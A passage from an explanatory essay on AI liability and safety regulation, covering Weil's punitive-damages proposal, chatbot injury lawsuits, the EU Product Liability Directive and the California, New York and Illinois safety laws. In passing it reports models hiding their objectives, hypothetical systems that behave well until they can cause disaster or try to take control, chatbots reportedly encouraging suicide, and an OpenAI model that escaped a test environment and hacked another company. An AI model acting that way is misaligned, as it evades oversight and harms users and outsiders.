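Weil suggests having independent evaluators estimate the chance that the model was capable of causing a particular disaster, and then the chance that it would do so if capable. A 2% chance of having the ability and a 0.5% chance of using it would give a 0.01% chance of the disaster. Adding up the estimates for different disasters gives a minimum for the total risk, because the evaluators may have missed some. The second estimate will be hardest to make for models that can hide their objectives, and Anthropic has warned investors that its models are getting better at this.

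The jury also has to judge the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it before the accident. Weil says evaluators may use the accident to decide which dangers to investigate, but shouldn't raise their estimates of the risk because of it. That is difficult for anyone who has just heard from the victims. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a fixed formula that increases the award for each warning sign present in the accident, such as whether the system was improving itself. The formula would give juries less discretion, but Weil considers it arbitrary and expects juries to argue over whether each sign was present.

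Weil responds to the general problem by arguing that any policy on AI risk depends on such estimates, and that a jury at least knows how a system failed, unlike an official who writes rules in advance. Juries also don't need to be accurate in every case, because developers will still expect to pay about the right amount if the errors cancel out.

Errors in jury awards average out only if developers can pay the highest awards. Suppose the correct award is $10 billion, but nine juries in ten award $1 billion and the tenth awards $91 billion, so the average is correct. But a developer with $30 billion would pay only $3.9 billion on average, because it couldn't pay most of the largest award. Unpredictable juries would therefore weaken the incentive even if their awards were correct on average.

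### Legal and financial limits on the award

American law would block most of these awards today. Courts allow punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which is harder to prove than negligence. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely satisfy due process. If the accident in the example did $10 million of harm, a $10 billion award would be 1,000 times as much. At nine times the compensation, the jury could add at most $90 million, and the developer would expect to pay $900,000 in punitive damages for a risk that costs society $100 million.

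The limit isn't absolute. In 1993 the Court upheld an award of 526 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm than it did. But that defendant had acted in bad faith, and the potential harm was far easier to estimate than that of a global disaster. Weil hopes that a law passed in advance would satisfy the Court's concern about fair warning, since developers would know what they might owe. State legislatures could also remove the requirement of malice or recklessness. Weil told AXRP that judges were unlikely to make these changes themselves, noting that they hadn't followed Polinsky and Shavell's advice.

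Even if an award is lawful, the developer must be able to pay it. Anthropic could pay $10 billion out of the $131 billion in cash it had in October 2026. But the required award grows as the accident becomes less likely. For the same $100 million risk, it would exceed all of that cash if the chance of the accident were below about 0.08%.

The problem is much worse for human extinction. Weil proposes that a developer that ran a one-in-a-million risk of extinction should pay a millionth of its cost. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, which puts the cost of losing 8 billion people at $80 quadrillion and the developer's share at $80 billion, even without counting future generations. If the smaller accident that led to the award had only a 1% chance of happening, the award would have to be $8 trillion to make the expected payment $80 billion. The proposal could work for a small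 risk of a $1 trillion disaster, but on these figures no developer could pay the award for even a tiny risk of extinction unless smaller accidents were very likely.

Weil would also require developers to hold liability insurance, partly so that a cautious insurer would have to agree before a dangerous model was released. Insurance could increase how much a developer can pay, but Weil estimates that policies reach only about $10 billion.

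### When there is no smaller accident

Because the disaster itself might leave no court to award damages, the proposal works only if smaller accidents are likely to happen first. Weil expects some of these accidents to come from AI systems that pursue only a short-term goal, whether or not they are caught, and others from systems that try to take control and fail. The threat of damages can influence developers who have never paid any, as long as they expect that an accident would lead to an award.

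But the most dangerous system might be one that behaves perfectly until it can cause a disaster. Its developer would have little chance of paying punitive damages, however large they were. In discussing *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the proposal, Weil accepts that liability would probably not deter such risks enough. He also warns that developers might learn to prevent the small accidents without making disasters less likely. The formula's elasticities are meant to discourage this, but they are among the hardest numbers for a jury to estimate.

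### Would liability discourage useful AI?

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, favour a smaller role for liability. According to Weil's reply, one of their concerns is that strict liability might hinder innovation. Weil answers that developers would abandon only projects whose risks exceeded their benefits, and would look for ways to make the others safer.

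Evidence from other industries suggests that liability can either encourage or discourage research. A 1993 study of American manufacturers by W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that average liability costs increased research and development spending relative to sales by about 15%. The effect was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing methods, as one would expect if companies were redesigning products to make them safer. At very high levels, liability costs reduced research and development spending relative to sales.

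Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that liability had a large negative effect on innovation in medical implants. After the maker of a faulty jaw implant went bankrupt in 1990, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of material for each implant. DuPont won nearly all the cases but spent tens of millions of dollars on them. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Patents for implants fell by 36% relative to those for other medical devices, while the suppliers' patents for the materials themselves did not change significantly.

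The implant study is a better warning for AI companies that build on someone else's model than for frontier developers. DuPont could give up a tiny market and keep its other customers. A developer facing strict liability for every use of its model might similarly refuse to serve hospitals, or charge them much more, but it couldn't abandon AI without closing its main business. Patent counts are also weak evidence of whether the lost implants would have been safe or useful. Still, the study shows that liability can stop innovation at companies that nobody has sued, because their suppliers withdraw.

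Neither study tested anything like Weil's punitive awards. A developer might easily cope with expecting to pay $100 million on average, while its investors could worry much more about a single $10 billion bill.

Even perfectly accurate liability could discourage too much AI development if developers don't receive most of the benefits. William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, with most of the rest going to consumers. Suppose a system is worth $900 million a year to its developer and $1 billion to everyone else, and costs $1,193 million in precautions and remaining expected harm. Society would gain about $700 million from it, but under strict liability the developer would lose about $300 million and wouldn't release it. The developer would release it under negligence and make about $200 million, because it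 wouldn't have to pay for the harm that remained after it took reasonable precautions.

Weil proposes subsidising the benefits directly. Excusing developers from liability also acts as a subsidy, but it gives the most to the most dangerous systems. A system with $500 million of remaining expected harm would gain ten times as much from the exemption as one with $50 million, even if they were equally useful. A direct subsidy could reward both equally, though officials would have to estimate benefits that are as uncertain as the risks.

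Some frontier developers may also earn more than they add to society. In the race described earlier, coming first was worth $20 billion more than coming second, even though the rival would have supplied much the same model. Most of that $20 billion came from customers the rival would otherwise have served, so little of it was a gain to society that could justify leaving strangers to pay for accidents.

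## What AI companies can be made to pay under present law

Weil's version of strict liability and punitive damages is still a proposal. According to Ramakrishnan, negligence is currently the only part of American tort law, the law on compensating people for injuries, that clearly applies to AI developers. Some courts may also apply product liability, and the European Union is about to do so. A developer's potential liability depends partly on where the victim lives, and even more on whether the victim was physically hurt or only lost money.

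### Injuries to chatbot users

The leading American ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from a federal trial court in Florida. Character Technologies is a start-up whose app lets people chat with fictional characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old, began using it in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google.

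The companies argued that the app wasn't a product and that the First Amendment protected what its characters said. The judge let the defective design claim go ahead and, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), rejected the view that software can never be a product. The ruling covered faults in the app, such as an alleged lack of age checks, but not the ideas its characters expressed. The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress failed, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

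Google also stayed in the case. Garcia alleged that engineers had first built the start-up's model at Google, and that Google then helped integrate its technology into the app. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* explains that, if this was true, Google could be liable as a component maker. This makes it harder for a large developer to leave its riskiest products to start-ups that can't pay damages. But Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* notes that the two companies had a "complex history". Google had also licensed the start-up's technology and rehired its founders. A developer that only sells access to its model might have a better defence.

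The judge was deciding whether to dismiss the case early, so had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four related ones, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no higher court reviewed the judge's ruling. The companies didn't publish the terms. A confidential settlement still costs the company that pays it, but other developers and their insurers learn little about what the next case might cost them.

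OpenAI faces many more suits. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company over ChatGPT's part in his death. Other families followed, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of *Raine v. OpenAI* and 11 other cases. The lawyers' request for coordination described eight of the cases, five of them over deaths, with victims aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

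Coordinating the lawsuits saves time, but it doesn't settle whether ChatGPT is a product or whether OpenAI was careless. A federal ruling in April 2026 was also procedural. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported that Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, because related state cases wouldn't resolve all of the suit's claims.

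In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families, announced three more cases, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. The same month, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over a schedule that ChatGPT allegedly designed for reducing her medication. They say ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The plaintiffs in four of the eight San Francisco cases also argue that OpenAI broke a law meant to protect people, which can itself be proof of negligence. That argument doesn't require a court to call ChatGPT a product.

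These cases could also test the liability limits in OpenAI's terms. Relatives who sue over a death can argue that they never agreed to those terms. That argument is harder for a surviving user, such as the Florida pastor in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, who says bad advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

State governments are also suing. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other state attorneys general followed on October 14, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. Texas sued the company and Altman in October under state consumer protection law, Law360 reported in *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety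 Claims*.

A state that sues over misleading claims doesn't have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death. Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, so if a court counted 100,000 misled users as separate violations, the maximum would be $1 billion. The money would go mainly to the state but would cost the developer as much as compensation would. But because these penalties depend on what a company promised, it could reduce them by promising less instead of making its product safer.

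### Why the product question matters

*Garcia* hasn't settled the question for the rest of the country. Ramakrishnan writes that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service, and *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have usually called it a service.

A victim who can't use product liability can still sue for negligence, but has to show what the developer did wrong. Ramakrishnan expects that victims of shocking behaviour, such as a chatbot encouraging a child's suicide, could usually find enough evidence to reach a jury. But the cost of finding it reduces what a claim is worth. Suppose a family has a 50% chance of winning $5 million, and would have to spend $1 million on experts and documents. Going to court is worth $1.5 million to the family, so the family might settle for little more than that. If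 the model's behaviour were enough evidence by itself, and the cost fell to $200,000, the same claim would be worth $2.3 million.

Ramakrishnan proposes that courts adopt a "behavioral malfunction" rule. Roughly, if a model did something clearly wrong, the jury could find the developer negligent without further proof of carelessness. The victim would still have to show that the model's behaviour caused the harm.

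This would also help victims who have no product claim because the developer never sold the model that harmed them, such as one that escaped during testing or was stolen.

### Large-scale harm

Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey considered larger disasters in *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 primer for RAND, a research organisation. They concluded that careless developers already face substantial legal risk, above all if they skip safety practices that leading companies follow. They also expected courts in different states to reach different answers, particularly in cases where criminals misuse a model.

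A victim has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, broke that duty, and caused their loss by doing so. The rulings since 2024 have mostly concerned harm to individuals, but they and Ramakrishnan's later article help show where a claim over a disaster would be difficult.

Under negligence law, anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk of physical injury generally has a duty to take reasonable care. The duty is much narrower for purely financial or emotional harm. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer. If a human employee had committed the fraud, the employer might well have to pay. But the customer may have no claim under existing negligence law, because the agent isn't a legal person and the developer had no duty to prevent a purely financial loss.

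Courts limit these claims partly because financial losses spread so far. A builder who carelessly cuts a power cable can stop work at hundreds of businesses without damaging their property. The limit is very important for AI because much of the damage from cyberattacks is financial loss of this kind. The clinic in the earlier example might lose its claim even if the developer was plainly careless, and courts disagree about whether damaged data counts as damaged property. A patient whose illness got worse because treatment was delayed would be in a stronger position on this point.

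Ramakrishnan proposes widening the duty so that developers must take reasonable care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person committed them.

In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked another company's online database. A product liability claim would be difficult, because OpenAI hadn't sold the model to anyone involved. The federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets victims sue hackers, but it doesn't allow them to sue under the Act over negligently designed software. The hacked company could still sue for ordinary negligence. The escape would help show that OpenAI was careless, but the company would also need a loss that courts recognise.

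**Causation.** After an anonymous attack, victims often cannot prove that the model made the difference. Proof is easier when they know who used the model, because the developer may have a record of the conversation. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI over a former boyfriend who she feared would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. The judge ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs and keep his account locked, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The developer of a freely downloadable model usually has no such records, so people harmed through its use would have less evidence.

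**Misuse by someone else.** A criminal's decision to attack can relieve the developer of liability, but generally not if the risk of such an attack is what made the developer's conduct careless. A case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University could become an early test. The widow of a man who died says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman intended and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

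The same defence would be weaker after a biological attack. In June 2026, Ramakrishnan notes, OpenAI reported that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. After such a warning, a developer could hardly call that kind of misuse unforeseeable, although it could still argue that its safeguards were reasonable. In the stalking case, OpenAI said it had suspended the account as soon as it heard about the danger. A developer that receives a warning about a particular user and does nothing is probably much more exposed to liability than one that never learned of the threat.

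### Europe's new rules for software

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, including AI systems that people use online. It exempts free, open-source software that is not supplied as part of a business.

Victims must show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, but not that the developer was careless. A developer therefore doesn't have to pay for every accident, whereas it would under the pure strict liability of the economic model. It can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although countries may drop this defence. The defence depends on what anyone could have known, so a developer can't use it just because it avoided testing its own model.

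The biggest change for AI may be in how victims prove their case. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as safety tests, while protecting its trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court makes the same presumption if the product broke mandatory safety rules or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, much as Ramakrishnan proposes for America. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The developer can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

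In the invented cases from earlier, a European subscriber who ended up in hospital after bad advice about medicines could claim the full cost if the chatbot was defective. The $100 cap wouldn't apply, because companies can't use a contract to exclude or limit this liability. The retailer couldn't use the directive to recover its deleted data or lost sales, because only individuals can claim and the data was for business use. The clinic couldn't claim either, but its patients could sue over physical injuries even though they had never used the model. The criminal's involvement wouldn't reduce what the developer owed them. They would still have to show that the model was defective, and it is far from obvious that a model is defective because it helped a criminal.

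A separate AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have made it easier to sue careless developers for some of the losses that the product rules exclude. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims like the clinic's therefore depend on national law. German courts, for example, are much less willing than French ones to award damages for purely financial losses.

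National law matters even for product claims, because each government has to write the directive into its own legislation. If a country misses the deadline, victims there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a company. They would have to rely on the older national rules, which courts would interpret in line with the directive as far as they could.

### Plans to widen or override liability in America

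The Trump administration says it wants to rely on liability. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks have argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules. But legal experts doubt that present law is strong enough, and there are few precedents on who pays for the harm a rogue agent causes. If the government relies on liability law as it stands, developers may face neither strict rules nor predictable damages.

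Since January 2026, a California law called AB 316 has barred companies that develop, modify or use an AI system from arguing in their defense that it acted autonomously. They can still argue that they were careful, or that the harm was unforeseeable. The law doesn't give victims new grounds to sue. Bills in Illinois, Connecticut and some other states would instead protect companies that meet certain conditions.

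The broadest liability bill in Congress is the AI LEAD Act, which senators from both parties introduced in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products nationwide and let individuals and state attorneys general sue developers on grounds including defective design and missing warnings. A business sued over a model it deployed could ask the court to dismiss it from the case if the developer was available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). That would give businesses a reason to choose developers that could pay damages.

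Two proposals from autumn 2026 target AI agents. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Depending on its wording, the bill could help companies like the one that OpenAI's model hacked. A week later, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Bystanders currently have the weakest protection, so this draft addresses a larger gap than one that helped only customers.

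In September, Senate negotiators from both parties were drafting a third plan, which is harder to judge because they hadn't published a text. The bill would give the most advanced developers a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If only the government could enforce the new duty, and the override also reached state negligence claims, the bill could reduce what developers owe victims while appearing to make the law stricter.

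Other drafts would override less. The Great American AI Act, which Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released in June, would suspend state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That wording probably wouldn't affect negligence law, which applies to everybody. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) concluded that a Republican Senate draft from March would impose a duty of care and override some state AI rules, but may leave much general state law in place.

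These bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before the new session begins in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers. They plan bills on independent testing and consumer protection, and may clarify when AI companies are responsible for harm, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Trump could veto them, but liability is one of the few approaches that members of the administration and senators from both parties have all supported. They could still disagree about whether to strengthen it or leave it as it is.

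### Who pays for which harm

Anthropic agreed to pay copyright owners $1.5 billion in a settlement, the clearest example so far of outsiders making an AI developer pay. For other harms, the likely outcome of a claim depends on the kind of loss.

| Harm | United States | European Union, for new products |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's advice injures a user | Developer, if the user proves negligence or, in some courts, a defect | Developer, if the chatbot was defective |
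| A user injures a bystander with a model's help | Unsettled; depends largely on whether the developer should have foreseen it | Developer, if a defect contributed |
| An agent destroys a business customer's data | Customer, above the cap in the contract | Customer, above the cap in the contract |
| A cyberattack costs a stranger income | Usually the stranger | Depends on national law |

Present law gives developers the most reason to prevent physical injuries to people whose chatbot use can be traced. Each claim may be small for a company with billions in revenue, but similar claims can add up, and the developer's records often contain the evidence. Large financial losses to people who have no dealings with the developer are much more likely to go uncompensated.

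Suppose an agent breaks into payment systems on its own and causes $20 billion in physical injury and property damage and $80 billion in lost business. If American courts allowed claims only for the injury and property damage, the developer would owe at most $20 billion, even if every victim could prove negligence. On the invented care curve, meeting the legal standard of care is worth the cost only when the developer has about $37 billion or more at stake, so with $20 billion at stake it would spend nothing on care. Easier access to evidence wouldn't change that, but a wider duty, such as the one Ramakrishnan proposes, could make the developer liable for the other $80 billion.

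## Safety rules, and legal protection for companies that follow them

A developer pays damages only after an accident, and only if the victims can win in court and collect the money. Safety rules apply before an accident, so they can influence even a developer that victims could not identify or that could not pay them. But how well a rule works depends on how much its writers know about the danger.

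### When rules do better than lawsuits

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, proposed four tests for choosing between liability and regulation: whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

The case for liability is stronger when companies know more than regulators about the risks. A company that expects to pay for accidents will use everything it knows to prevent them, while a regulator can require only the precautions it knows about. Frontier developers know far more than legislators about how they train and test their models. But nobody can reliably predict what a new model will do, and a developer keen to release one may underestimate its dangers. Officials may also know enough to require basic precautions that every developer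 needs, such as protecting model weights from theft.

Anthropic could pay for a mistake that costs a customer $50,000, or even $20 billion in damages, but not $1 trillion, so the threat of damages is weakest for the largest disasters. Developers are also unlikely to be sued after an anonymous cyberattack or when victims lose only money, though a suit is more likely when a chatbot has injured a user whose conversations the developer stored.

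Liability normally costs less to administer than safety rules, because courts deal only with accidents that happen, while inspectors have to check careful and careless companies alike. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so even an expensive yearly inspection of each would cost little compared with the harm at stake.

Together, the tests favour lawsuits for everyday harm to customers and rules for catastrophes. Shavell proposed a similar division for the rest of the economy, with typical accidents left mainly to liability and direct limits on serious hazards to health or the environment.

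Most activities need some regulation and some liability. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, found that using both is generally better, because the regulator lacks information and injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay. The care curve from earlier shows how the two fit together. Suppose one developer's system could cause $200 billion of harm and another's $50 billion, and each developer expects to pay for only half of the harm it causes. The regulator can't tell them apart, so it has to set the same minimum level of care for both.

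| Policy | Care by the more dangerous developer | Care by the less dangerous one | Total care plus expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $693m | none | $2.69bn |
| Best single rule alone | $805m | $805m | $2.61bn |
| Minimum of $347m, plus liability | $693m | $347m | $2.54bn |

The single rule makes the less dangerous developer spend more than twice what it should, while the more dangerous one still spends too little. In the last row, the minimum requires care from the developer that would have no reason to take any under liability alone, and liability makes the other spend well above the minimum.

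### Testing before release

A safety rule can require developers to test an AI model without telling them how to build a safe one. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) studies such a rule. In the paper's model, a developer chooses how far its algorithm will go beyond existing ones. The further it goes, the less anyone knows about the harm it might do to outsiders. The developer can sell it to everyone at once, or first try it on a small group to learn how harmful it is.

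Liability alone would be enough if the developer could always pay for the harm it caused. Even when the developer can't pay, combining liability with compulsory testing comes close to the best possible outcome if testing is cheap.

For example, suppose a developer with $30 billion has a new system that would earn $5 billion but has a 10% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. Releasing it untested would cost society $5 billion on average. But the developer can't lose more than its $30 billion, so it has a 90% chance of gaining $5 billion and a 10% chance of losing $30 billion. It expects to gain $1.5 billion, and goes ahead. Now suppose a test reveals whether the system is dangerous. If it is, the developer won't release it, because it knows that doing so would bankrupt it. Limited assets therefore distort the developer's decision much more when a disaster is unlikely than when the developer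 knows it would happen.

The test result is worth $3 billion to this developer. If the test delayed the release at a cost of $4 billion, the developer would skip it, even though society would still gain from testing. The test therefore has to be mandatory. Liability then gives the developer a reason to act on the result, so a regulator does not have to approve each release.

The model assumes that the test reveals the harm perfectly. If the test caught only half of dangerous systems, a system that passed would still have just over a 5% chance of causing the $100 billion of harm. The developer would release it, and society would lose slightly on average. This assumption is a serious limitation for frontier AI models that can conceal their objectives. A trial also has to stay small, but the OpenAI model that hacked another company in July 2026 had escaped from a test.

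Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) recommended a different policy in a later version of the paper, which assumes that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society and that the regulator can't see what they believe. A developer that thinks a disaster is almost impossible won't worry much about having to pay for one, and the regulator doesn't know how much to raise the charge to offset that optimism. The best policy under these assumptions has two stages. The regulator first decides whether the developer may release the system widely or must test it on a limited group, then uses the results to allow a wider release or order a withdrawal. More than 50 financial regulators already use trials like this, called sandboxes.

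The earlier version lets the developer decide what the test results mean, while the later one gives that decision to the regulator. Which is better depends on whether officials could judge the results better than an optimistic developer would. Some developers run such trials voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give only selected users access to its Claude Mythos model, partly to learn about the risks before a wider release.

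### What California, New York and Illinois require

American states have so far asked for much less than either version of that policy. California came closest with SB 1047, which its legislature passed in 2024. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. If a violation hurt someone, the state could have sought a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out the largest models even when people used them for low-risk tasks.

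A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which relies on disclosure. Large developers must report serious incidents to the state and publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that the law caps penalties at $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. That cap applies to the state's fines, and victims can still sue for negligence.

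New York followed with the RAISE Act, which originally allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An amendment in March 2026 cut both limits by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reported that the state had also dropped a requirement for independent audits after months of negotiation heavily influenced by the industry.

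Illinois brought back the audit requirement with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. The law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

| Law | Maximum fine, first violation | Later violations | Yearly independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10% of the model's computing cost, if someone was harmed | 30% | Yes |
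| California's SB 53 | $1m | $1m | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1m | $3m | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | $1m | $3m | Yes, from 2028 |

SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of $100 million for a model that cost $1 billion in computing power. Most duties in the three laws that passed apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. A $1 million fine would be about 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest of these developers, and a much smaller share for the largest. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, or about $90 million a day, so it took in $1 million about every 16 minutes and $3 million about every 48 minutes.

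Fines of this size can get a developer to file a report, but not to accept a costly delay. In the race described earlier, each percentage point of the chance of being first was worth $200 million, so a $3 million fine would do little to deter a developer that was willing to break its own safety framework to win.

A developer could also write a weaker safety framework, because the Illinois auditor checks whether it has followed the law and its own published framework, and a modest framework is easier to follow. The trade group NetChoice objected in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) that there are no recognised standards for auditing frontier models and no certified auditors. That is a fair description of 2026, but the audits don't start until 2028, and auditors are unlikely to develop methods unless developers are required to buy audits.

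Schwarcz and Wolff defend the emphasis on disclosure. They doubt that tougher liability would make many kinds of AI system safer, partly because insurers couldn't measure the risks well enough to reward careful companies. Reports on incidents and safeguards would at least show governments and insurers what goes wrong and what prevents it. They concede that regulators face much the same difficulty as insurers in deciding which safeguards to require.

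Disclosure can also strengthen liability. Neither the New York law nor the Illinois one lets victims sue over a violation, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). But a victim who sues for ordinary negligence could use the developer's framework as evidence of the precautions it considered reasonable, and an audit report might show that the developer skipped them. Liability for negligence could matter far more to a large developer than the fine.

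OpenAI publicly backed SB 53 in August 2026, a month after its models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. An expert told Fortune (2026) that this support might also help the company keep its lead by hindering competitors. Rules with high fixed costs can have that effect, but these laws exempt start-ups with little revenue from most duties.

### The Illinois liability shield

A safe harbour gives a company legal protection if it meets stated conditions. Negligence law already offers something similar, since a developer that takes reasonable care is not liable, but the developer learns what a court considers reasonable only after an accident. A safe harbour sets the conditions in advance, and its effect on safety depends on how demanding they are.

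The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) would have required very little of developers. A developer would not have been liable for "critical harms" unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. The bill defined these as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, caused by either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

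In return, the developer had to publish a safety protocol and follow it before release, and publish a summary of its test results. It could redact trade secrets from both. The bill listed topics for the protocol to cover, including tests, risk thresholds and security, but set no minimum standard for any of them. A developer that already had a similar protocol could qualify instead by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety code for such models, or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models.

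Suppose the paperwork and the promised tests cost the hypothetical developer $20 million a year. If it didn't have to pay damages, it would have no financial reason to spend more, and the yearly risk of its $100 billion disaster would be 1.9% instead of 0.5%. Courts could still punish recklessness, but much carelessness isn't reckless. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, that the bill set the bar "very low", because liability for highly dangerous activities typically doesn't depend on the company's state of mind.

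The thresholds would also have given developers good reason to prevent moderately large accidents but much less reason to stop them from growing. A developer whose carelessness led to $900 million of damage could have owed all of it, but at $1.1 billion it would have owed nothing. A developer that deliberately let the damage pass $1 billion would have lost the protection, but one that had merely neglected its emergency plans would probably have kept it.

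OpenAI testified for the bill in the spring of 2026. Its representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, warned against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and called for a federal framework (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). This is a reasonable argument for making states' reporting rules match, but not for taking away the claims of catastrophe victims.

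Anthropic opposed SB 3444, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and supported SB 3261, which required safety plans and incident reports. Munis reported that SB 3261 would also have made developers liable when their models seriously harmed children. The sponsor of SB 3444, Senator Bill Cunningham, soon said the final bill was unlikely to keep such sweeping protection, according to PPC Land (2026). An advocacy group that supported SB 3261, the Secure AI Project, said 90% of people it polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. Few people would favor an exemption described that way, but a much fairer question could still have found a large majority against it.

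In May OpenAI changed its position. "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," Niedermeyer wrote to the Illinois Senate, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. Niedermeyer said OpenAI had supported the bill for its common safety standards and had been "silent" on the safe harbor. That is hard to reconcile with Cunningham's description of the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI", because the safe harbor was its central provision. OpenAI had also joined Anthropic in endorsing SB 315, which Transformer describes as the successor to SB 3261.

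SB 3444 never came to a vote. The Senate sent it back to the Assignments committee on May 22 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026), and SB 315 became law six weeks later. Lawyers also call one of SB 315's provisions a safe harbour, but it only lets developers follow an equivalent federal standard instead of the state's and does not shield them from victims' claims.

### Private certifiers and partial protection

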